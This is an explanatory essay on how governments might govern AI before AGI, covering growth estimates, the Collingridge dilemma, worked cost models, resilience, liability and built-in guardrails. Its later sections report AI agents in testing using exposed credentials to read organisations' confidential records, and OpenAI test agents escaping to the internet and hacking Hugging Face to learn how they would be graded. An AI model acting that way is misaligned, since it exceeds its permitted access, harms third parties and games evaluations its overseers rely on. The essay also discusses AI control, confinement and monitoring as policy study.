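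Employment data do not depend on what workers think of their own output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, first reported in 2025 that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. One would expect this pattern if AI replaces the tasks that firms give to beginners. Firms may also have hired fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, in which case employment would fall before output rises.

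### Low and high estimates of economic growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the best-known low estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. For small changes, the productivity gain is roughly the product of these two figures, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

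The other extreme is explosive growth, which Davidson defined in a 2021 report as world output growing by more than 30% a year. He considered it plausible this century. At 30% a year, the economy would become almost 14 times as large in ten years. His argument relies on AI replacing workers, including researchers. A richer society could then build more AI systems, which would produce more inventions and more wealth, whereas today greater wealth does not automatically bring more people to invent things.

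| Assumption | Acemoglu's low estimate | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does | About 4.6% within ten years | Nearly all, including research |
| Effect on innovation | Little within the decade | Large, because AI produces new ideas |
| Adoption | Limited by cost and profitability | Fast enough for firms to reinvest the gains |
| Work that only people can do | Most of the economy | Too little to hold back growth |

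Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do, so the two estimates do not directly contradict each other. Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI over the next ten years, assuming abilities much like those researchers had already measured, so his figure is of little use for predicting the effects of a system that could do every job. Someone who expects AGI soon could accept his calculation but disagree with his assumptions about AI's abilities.

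Even very capable AI might not cause explosive growth if some essential work still needs people. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, AI does 70% of the work at almost no cost, and all workers move to the other 30%. Output can then rise to at most about 3.3 times its original level (1/0.3). An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in less than five years. It could keep growing at that rate only if AI took over the remaining tasks or consumers accepted substitutes for them, such as a machine's advice in place of a doctor's.

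## The case for setting rules before AGI arrives

People can argue for making rules early if they think that AGI might arrive soon and that a government that waits to see what happens may find it much harder to act. They don't need a firm date for AGI or a settled view of how fast its effects will spread. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the work of a group of futurists, warns that unless international rules, guardrails and continuous audits are in place before AGI arrives, a superintelligence could emerge that is "not to our liking". The group thought AGI could come within ten years and considered that possibility reason enough to start making rules.

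### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument for setting rules early goes back to David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of the first half of the problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those who benefit from it resist attempts to control it.

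Something like this may already be happening with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments first mandated at a 2023 summit, notes that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education. If a regulator found a serious flaw in one of these models, withdrawing it would disrupt all the services that relied on it.

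In a statement that the Millennium Project collected, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggests getting around the first half of the dilemma by releasing less powerful systems first and learning from how people use them, so that nobody has to get AGI right in one attempt. This produces knowledge that laboratory work cannot. But each release also creates customers and businesses with a reason to oppose later restrictions, which can make the second half of the dilemma worse. The lessons also may not apply to more capable systems, which can have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

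### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to prepare for a technology without predicting it. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, describes it in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He helped develop the approach for nanotechnology after a 2003 US law required research on the technology's social effects and regular public input. He stresses that "anticipate" here means to build up an ability beforehand, not to predict.

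The approach has three parts, which Guston thinks people have to carry out together:

- **Foresight** means working out several plausible futures and discussing them, instead of planning for the likeliest one. Guston's centre held a workshop with a laboratory that was designing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear. The researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.
- **Engagement** brings in the public. In 2008 the centre ran a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six places across the United States. Guston concluded that lay people could make discerning judgements about a technology that was still emerging, though he acknowledged concerns about the online sessions and the demands on participants.
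- **Integration** puts social scientists to work alongside the researchers. One project coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia, and some of the scientists changed their laboratory practice.

Guston wanted to widen a debate that was often limited to two choices, "doing" and "banning". He lists licences, liability, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct and treaties as options between the two. Someone can therefore support anticipatory governance of AGI while opposing a ban on building it.

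Guston's examples show that researchers will change their plans when outsiders raise questions early, but not that this spared society any harm, which would be very hard to establish. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to critics who thought that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists became complicit in scientists' hubris by working so closely with them. The first criticism also applies to AGI, because people define it so differently. The second is weaker for AI, which at least 700 million people were using every week by early 2026. The third may be stronger, since the most advanced research takes place inside companies that decide which outsiders to admit.

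### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but researchers need time to collect evidence about risks, and major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This would be a problem even if AI stayed as easy to control as it is now, because people could be harmed while researchers were still studying the risk. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so both supporters and opponents of early rules can cite the dilemma.

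There are already examples of the risks of both setting rules early and waiting for proof of danger. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computation when they answer questions, so a rule based on training alone could miss some of the most capable systems. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had proved that the models would do so, but waiting for proof might have meant waiting until there was an attack.

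Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that governments act on the best evidence available, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise the rules. Reviews would follow a fixed schedule, perhaps every three or six months. He rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. The proposal is sensible, but Xavier has not tested it, and revising rules can be hard. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it as a barrier to new competitors, so rules can become entrenched, much as technologies can.

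Some early rules can ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, so waiting will not necessarily reveal it. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A government unsure whether to restrict AI has good reason to want these measures, because they would help it decide.

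### Why waiting may be the costlier mistake

Supporters of early rules argue that a government can repeal a bad law but may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous system. Open-weight models are the clearest case because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall them afterwards. If researchers found a year after release that such a model could help people make weapons, people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

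In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. She uses the idea of a "wicked problem", which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social problems with no agreed definition and no final solution. She concludes that the transition to AGI is the best time to work out regulation and gain experience with it. She also cites the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, who warns that once companies have deployed AGI without specific rules, it will be too late to shape its place in society.

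But one of Rittel and Webber's ten characteristics is also a reason not to rush. They held that every attempt to solve a wicked problem has consequences that nobody can undo, and a regulation is such an attempt. Repealing a law does not bring back the firms that closed because of it or the research that nobody did. Rules are still easier to reverse than a pandemic, though strict rules are harder to reverse than mild ones.

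The second reason to start early is that institutions take years to build. Sarma and colleagues would let labour policy follow observed economic change, but they say that support for workers, including retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, would take years of legislative and administrative work. If a government needs four years to set up a programme and gets two years' notice of mass unemployment, it will be too late unless it has already begun the work. If the shortest forecasts are right, many preparations would not be ready in time even if they began today. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason to start now and prioritise measures that governments can carry out quickly.

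The third reason is that preparing too late may do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway. This comparison favours early action partly because it considers only the cheapest kind of preparation. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case, in which premature regulation protects large companies from competition and obstructs defensive uses of AI. These harms are real but easy to underestimate, since nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

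### Measures that help on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid choosing between these positions by sorting measures by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a method unlike today's, because they build general competence and do not assume any particular design. For example, a government can hire people who understand AI, learn to evaluate systems, track trends in their abilities and set up forums where countries can coordinate.

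Other measures are useful only if AGI arrives at a certain time. Strict safety requirements that take effect immediately make sense if it is near, while a wait-and-see approach to employment makes sense if it is distant. Suppose a government builds a detailed licensing system around the language models of 2026, and AGI comes in 2050 from a different kind of program. Companies will have paid to comply for more than twenty years, and the licensing system may not cover the new program. Sarma and colleagues would still allow such measures, but they ask governments to state which timeline a measure assumes and to reconsider it as evidence comes in.

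Measures that help on any timeline are easier to agree on, but they may not be enough. Government evaluators could find that a model is dangerous and have no legal power to stop its release. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would want that power in place soon, and would probably see a programme limited to expertise and monitoring as a way of putting off the difficult decision.

### A worked example

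A simple model shows when acting early is worth its cost. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future AI system will be dangerous, and that a dangerous system would do 100 units of harm. Rules cost 1 unit and halve the harm. Acting now has an expected cost of

1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.

The alternative is to wait and adopt the same rules only after a warning. Let *q* be the chance that, if the system is dangerous, a usable warning comes first. With a warning, society pays for the rules and suffers the reduced harm, a total of 51. Without one, it suffers the full 100. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of

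0.1 × (51*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 10 − 4.9*q*.

This is less than 6 only if *q* is above about 82%, so a government that puts its chance of getting a usable warning at 50% should act now.

If the chance of danger is 2%, waiting is better whenever there is any chance of a warning (*q* above zero). The expected loss is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 from acting now and 2 − 0.98*q* from waiting. At this probability, the rules prevent an expected harm of 1 unit, which only equals the burden they impose. Two people can therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how burdensome the rules would be, but disagree about whether to act. Some critics deny that anyone has a basis for choosing either probability.

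In the model, rules also work equally well early and late, but Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt this. Suppose late rules cost 5 units and prevent only a quarter of the harm because the technology is entrenched by then. With a 10% chance of danger, the expected loss from waiting is 10 − 2*q*, which is at least 8, so acting now is better even if a warning is certain. But early rules may target the wrong problems. If they prevent only a tenth of the harm, the expected loss from acting now is 10, and waiting for rules that halve the harm at a cost of 1 is better whenever there is any chance of a warning. How well people can design rules before they understand the technology may matter as much as the probability of danger.

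### The value of keeping options open

A government can also prepare for the rules without imposing them yet. Suppose it spends 0.2 units now on monitoring, trained staff and draft legislation, and this raises the chance of a usable warning from 50% to 90%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice under the original assumptions about the rules.

| Chance of danger | Rules now | Wait without preparing | Prepare, then wait |
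|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| 10% | 6.00 | 7.55 | 5.79 |
| 20% | 11.00 | 15.10 | 11.38 |

Preparing is better than simply waiting whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. People who disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 20% could therefore still agree to prepare. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. This value depends heavily on how much preparation improves the chance of acting in time, and the figures of 50% and 90% are guesses.

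Collingridge put more weight on keeping options open than on foresight. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he recommended keeping several technical options available so that society does not come to rely on any one of them. He also favoured systems that tolerate mistakes, and many small units over a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. AI has developed in nearly the opposite way, with a few very expensive models serving many users. A hospital could stop using a faulty model much more easily if it could switch between suppliers. Switching would help less if the replacement had the same fault, and Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

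Delay can remove options. If a government postpones a decision about open-weight models, a developer may publish one before the government decides.

The model also leaves out false alarms. If a safe system had a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, waiting would cost an extra 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 units when the chance of danger is 10%, and *q* would have to exceed about 85% instead of 82%. False alarms would matter much more if the rules were expensive. The model also adds everyone's costs together, although a company may earn the profits from a system while other people suffer the harm, so waiting could reduce the company's costs while raising society's.

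### Whether the argument justifies any precaution

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use unequal costs to defend almost any amount of spending on precaution, since they can always point to an unlikely catastrophe large enough to justify it. In the worked example, the expected harm without rules is 10 units. If someone claims a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100 million units, the expected harm is 100, and the case for rules looks ten times as strong.

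Each additional precaution is worth less than the last. If the expected harm is 10 units and each set of rules halves the harm that remains, the first set prevents 5 units, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If each set also imposes a burden of 1 unit, a government should stop after three, and doubling the assumed harm would justify only one more. A measure also has to be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. At a 10% chance of danger, adopting rules now is better than waiting unprepared but slightly worse than preparing first.

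Restricting AI could also lead to unlikely catastrophes, for example by delaying a system that would have stopped a pandemic or a major cyberattack. Anyone who counts very improbable harms from AI should count these too, and it is unclear which are larger. Very high stakes by themselves therefore do not favour precaution.

These replies limit the argument once someone has settled on a probability and a level of harm, but they do not supply either number. Their absence matters little for low-cost preparations, which are worthwhile in the example even if the chance of danger is only slightly above 1%, but it matters a great deal for strict rules. If the rules cost 20 units instead of 1 and still only halved the harm, they would be better than nothing only if the chance of danger exceeded 40%. Supporters would have to defend a probability that high, or show that the harm would be greater or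 the rules more effective.

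## The case against early restrictions, and for resilience instead

Opponents of early restrictions on AI want different things. Some think that innovators should not need permission and that governments should punish specific abuses as they arise. Others would accept quite a lot of regulation if it helped society withstand harm, but not if it kept powerful AI under the control of a few. Both groups tend to oppose licences for advanced models, so they are easy to mistake for a single group.

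### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a leading defender of "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting people build and sell new technology without prior approval. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) objects to precaution because it means presuming a technology is harmful until someone proves it safe. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would instead let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against specific abuses.

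One argument against early restrictions is that people discover many harms only by using a technology. A regulator testing the Bing chatbot before its release might well have overlooked long conversations, as its developers apparently did. Delay can also hurt people. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes the argument that when trying new things costs more, people change less and existing hazards go on causing harm. If an AI system could halve drug development time, patients would suffer for each year its approval was delayed.

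Early rules can also rest on wrong guesses. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the newsletter writer lockestep1776 reports that the state postponed it twice and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law dropped the risk assessments and kept disclosure and record-keeping. But legislators may have wanted to end a lawsuit more than to correct a mistake, since the AI company xAI had sued to block the original law and the Justice Department had intervened.

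Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms. A $2 million safety assessment would take 20% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that brings in $10 billion. A rule meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would put binding requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

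Trial and error works when people can notice their errors, trace them and survive them. They usually can when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they may not be able to when a system helps someone make a contagious pathogen. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats could cover such a system, but that depends on how much evidence makes a threat concrete. In 2025, companies added safeguards against biological weapons without proof of danger, and a strict reading of the exception would not have required them.

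In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir complain that some policymakers present precaution as Luddism. The phrase "guilty until proven innocent" fairly describes a licence, but not a duty to report accidents.

### The US administration's reasons

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to sue states over AI laws they consider "onerous" and to limit those states' access to some federal funds. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, explained the policy to Congress in January, saying that American innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty" to keep leading the world and that start-ups should not have to comply with many different state regulations (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026).

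Trump gave another reason at the United Nations in September, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Kratsios's reasons support one national standard, which could itself be binding, whereas Trump's argument counts against any rule that slows American companies. His argument assumes that the winner would keep its lead, but Narayanan and Kapoor think rival states can match the best models within months.

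The bipartisan proposal, published in June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, which is part of what the administration wants. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) expected members of the new Congress to favour heavier regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

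### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Thierer's worries about premature rules. But in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", they call the trade-off between regulation and innovation false, because clear rules can help a technology spread. For example, after the US aviation regulator settled the rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. They oppose drastic measures that assume AI may escape human control.

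They regard any probability of that as a personal judgement, because there is no reference class or precise model to base it on. In the worked model above, raising the chance of danger from 2% to 10% made immediate rules better than waiting unprepared. Published estimates differ by far more than that, so the choice of estimate can determine the choice of policy. The downsides of restricting AI are uncertain too, and a restriction might make a catastrophe more likely. People who count everyone who might ever live will also judge extinction to be far worse than other people do, and no evidence can settle which of them is right.

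A government cannot avoid this problem by refusing to put a number on the risk, because if it declines to restrict a technology, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify doing so. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, argues that even an improbable harm deserves priority if it is large enough. Applied without limits, this principle would justify almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

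They also object on political grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the state requires researchers to get a licence to train a model, it owes them reasons they could accept without already believing in superintelligence. California's AI safety bill united its opponents in 2024, and it gave many of them no such reasons. Some were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority.

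This principle is hard to apply when people disagree about whether an activity endangers others. Someone who reasonably fears a new AI system has not agreed to the risk, and could object to a policy of doing nothing much as a developer objects to a licence. The principle is therefore a better reason to choose mild measures over strict ones than to do nothing.

### Why they oppose nonproliferation

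Nonproliferation means limiting the number of actors who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning open-weight models. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because it is very hard to build a weapon without enriched uranium. The methods for building AI, however, are already widely known, and training is getting cheaper. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model with given abilities fell threefold every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government that began by monitoring a few data centres would have to monitor many more, and criminals could ignore the licensing requirement.

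Narayanan and Kapoor think even successful restrictions would leave society fragile. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same few models, an attacker could use one flaw against all of them, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of one model's weights could also undo years of restrictions, and society would be worse prepared if it had neglected other defences. Restrictions would also mean that only researchers at the few permitted companies had the deep access that safety research needs.

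This is a stronger argument against relying on restrictions than against using them at all. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They accept that well-conducted evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A few months might be enough to repair a serious flaw in widely used software, but not to rebuild a country's disease surveillance.

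### Four groups of resilience measures

The 2025 essay sorts resilience measures into four groups. The names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Capacity to understand and respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, AI literacy | Still useful |
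| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, help for defenders to adopt AI | Still useful |
| Wider distribution of AI | Competition, open-weight models, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different expectations of AI can agree on everything they recommend except wider distribution. They admit that wider distribution might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still recommend pursuing distribution cautiously and being ready to change course.

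Some of these measures would be easier to reverse than others. A government could replace several regulators with one, or stop subsidising AI for defence, but it could not recall an open-weight model from everyone who had downloaded it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible within ten years could therefore support most of the measures in the table but reject open releases of the most capable models.

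### Reporting, early warning and defence

Incident reporting can reveal harms that the victims have missed. In late 2026 CERT-In, India's national agency for cyber incidents, announced that AI developers had told it about models accessing the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had used exposed passwords and similar credentials to read business records, some of them confidential. The authorities knew only because the developers chose to tell them. The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* points out that none of the organisations seemed to have noticed.

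OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and announced a system for disclosing others, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The main argument for making disclosure compulsory is that a company can abandon a voluntary system when disclosure becomes embarrassing. lockestep1776 writes that California gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and that from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours.

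Whistleblower protection addresses incidents that a company knows about but does not report, by stopping employers from punishing staff who disclose dangers. The bipartisan proposal in Congress includes it for employees of AI companies. But it helps only if someone inside the company recognises the problem and someone outside can act on the information.

An early-warning system looks for signs of an attack or a dangerous new ability before the damage spreads. CERT-In found a criminal campaign that used publicly available AI hacking tools to cut the time between breaking in and doing the final damage from days to a few hours. Even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be too slow to help the victim of such an attack, although a report could still help other potential targets. Warnings about fast attacks probably have to come from monitoring the targets' own networks.

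Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by cybersecurity, where tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but defenders could run them on their own systems with much deeper access. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies find this work harder to afford than large technology companies do. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose paying experts to test these institutions' systems and rewarding people who report flaws in them.

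Advocates of resilience would defend against biological attacks by focusing on the steps after someone obtains instructions. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can better screen orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI and expects states to have these abilities even if companies keep them from most criminals. Screening commercial orders would do little against a state that can make its own materials. Defence is also slower in biology than in computing, because a company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, made and given to people one by one.

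### Liability and insurance

Liability appeals to people who distrust forecasts because it does not depend on them. If a company has to pay for the harm its product causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires only proof that the product caused the harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear.

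Under either rule, the victim has to prove causation. Suppose a criminal finds a flaw in a hospital's software with one company's model, writes the attack with another's and delivers it with a free tool. The hospital can prove that it lost money, but it may not be able to prove that the criminal needed either model. Nobody can sue over an intrusion they have not noticed, so the Indian organisations could not have sued if the developers had kept quiet. Liability could also discourage disclosure, since a company that has to pay for the incidents it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Liability therefore works better alongside compulsory reporting, with a penalty for concealment that is larger than the claim.

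Very large harms are different because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million. If a precaution that removed the danger cost $200 million a year, society would gain from it, but the company would save money by taking the risk.

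Compulsory insurance can reduce this gap. An insurer must pay claims up to the policy's limit, so it has a reason to inspect the company and charge less for good safeguards. The company then pays for its risks every year, even if nothing goes wrong. If the policy in the example covered $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. That is twice the company's own expected loss, but still only a tenth of the expected damage.

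Insurers would also find it hard to set the premium, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes. An insurer might guess, or exclude catastrophes from the policy. Liability and insurance work best for harms that happen often enough to generate claims, such as faulty advice or small data breaches. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that liability may discourage people from developing useful technology. This could be a serious problem for volunteers who release software for free.

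### Whether AGI is hype

Some critics think companies' promises about AGI distort the whole debate. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean overpromising about a transformation so distant and vaguely defined that almost nobody can check the claims. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product disappoints, but a promise without a date can attract investment indefinitely. The paper lists four uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open-ended: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. It cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profits of at least $100 billion rather than by any technical achievement.

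Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness also influences policy. Companies can present AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results. Executives who warn about its dangers can present themselves as best placed to manage it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly criticizes technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and say that only they can keep people safe from it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from who approves AI systems and who checks their outputs.

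This is a theoretical paper based on selected statements. It gives good reasons to ask who benefits from claims about AGI, but a company can benefit from a claim that is true. The paper is also careless in places. It puts the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training after Altman's testimony to the US Senate, although its own dates put the letter in March and the hearing in May.

The critique of AGI hype also doesn't support permissionless innovation. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the hype helps companies escape democratic control, and Trump's claim that the winner of the race wins everything is arguably an example of such hype. Someone persuaded by this critique could reject rules about hypothetical superintelligence and still want much stricter rules for AI systems that companies already sell.

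### Whether AI risks need extraordinary government action

Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) started an exchange about whether resilience is enough. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly. But he thought its unexpected abilities made its risks unlike those of earlier technologies and justified "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers little protection from these risks, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool.

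They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration.

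None of these features rules out a measure, but each calls for a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest and mandatory government approval of every new model much more extreme. They ask supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop, since each more capable generation of models could be used to justify further powers.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good example of what a country can lose by restricting a general-purpose tool, but it is less helpful for judging a system that might help someone start a pandemic. Encryption could help a criminal hide his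 messages, but not make a pathogen.

Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is also a good argument against relying on it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US federal government is bad at. Restricting a few companies is much simpler, and the president can sometimes do it alone. Well-run resilience programmes may be better than clumsy restrictions, but a government that cannot organise help for its hospitals may be unable to run them well.

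### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They were looking for information about how the test would grade them. Kapoor and Narayanan published a reassessment of their position in September. They had argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. They now accept that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single area such as cybersecurity, where they now think it plausible that AI will shift the balance towards attackers.

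These are substantial concessions, because the 2025 essay relied heavily on companies' incentives. It argued that nobody would trust an AI system with important work until it had behaved well in less important work. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the attack. If those reasons were not enough to make a leading company use such methods, there is a case for binding standards that does not depend on forecasting superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan now support standards for how AI companies organise their safety work, and more spending on control, meaning methods that limit what a system can do even if it pursues the wrong aims. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed their view that control would be sufficient without alignment, which means making the system pursue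 the right aims.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think their framework is broadly right, partly because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework would hold "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes a discontinuity harder to dismiss as unlikely, though it is not one itself.

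## Guardrails built into AI systems

Resilience limits the damage after an AI system causes harm. Researchers also try to build systems that do not cause harm. This is difficult when nobody can predict what a system will be able to do or which situations it will face, and some proposals require much more foresight than others.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorted the proposals of its day into three classes. Societal measures include regulating or abandoning AGI research. External constraints restrict a system from outside, for example by isolating it from other computers. Internal constraints make a system safe through its design. The table lists the seven proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy found most promising, with their nearest current equivalents, some only loosely related.

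| Proposal | Class | Nearest equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Society | Laws for developers of the most capable models |
| Merging people with machines | Society | Brain implants |
| Confinement | External | Isolated environments for testing agents |
| "Oracle AI", which only answers questions | Internal | Predictors without goals of their own |
| Motivational weaknesses, which make a system easier to control | Internal | Training for short-term results |
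| Value learning, in which a system works out what people value | Internal | Training on human and AI judgements of answers |
| Human-like architectures | Internal | Little, since leading models do not copy the structure of the human mind |

Engineers can confine a system without knowing much about its aims. An agent with no network connection cannot attack another company's computers, whatever it is trying to do. But engineers have to foresee every way out. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and then hacked Hugging Face. A perfectly isolated system would also be useless, because nobody could read its answers. Monitoring and shutdown can deal with actions that nobody expected, if someone notices in time and can still stop the system.

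### Training to written principles

The leading developers train their models to follow written principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Anthropic's researchers published a method for using such a document in 2022:

1. A model answers a large number of prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers.
2. The model criticises each answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
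3. The retrained model produces pairs of answers to new prompts, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that fits the principles better.
4. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly.

OpenAI has also trained models to reason about the relevant parts of its specification before they answer. With either method, the principles affect the model only through what it has learned. Nothing checks its behaviour against the text the way a program checks a password. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and puts plain-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets at level 2.

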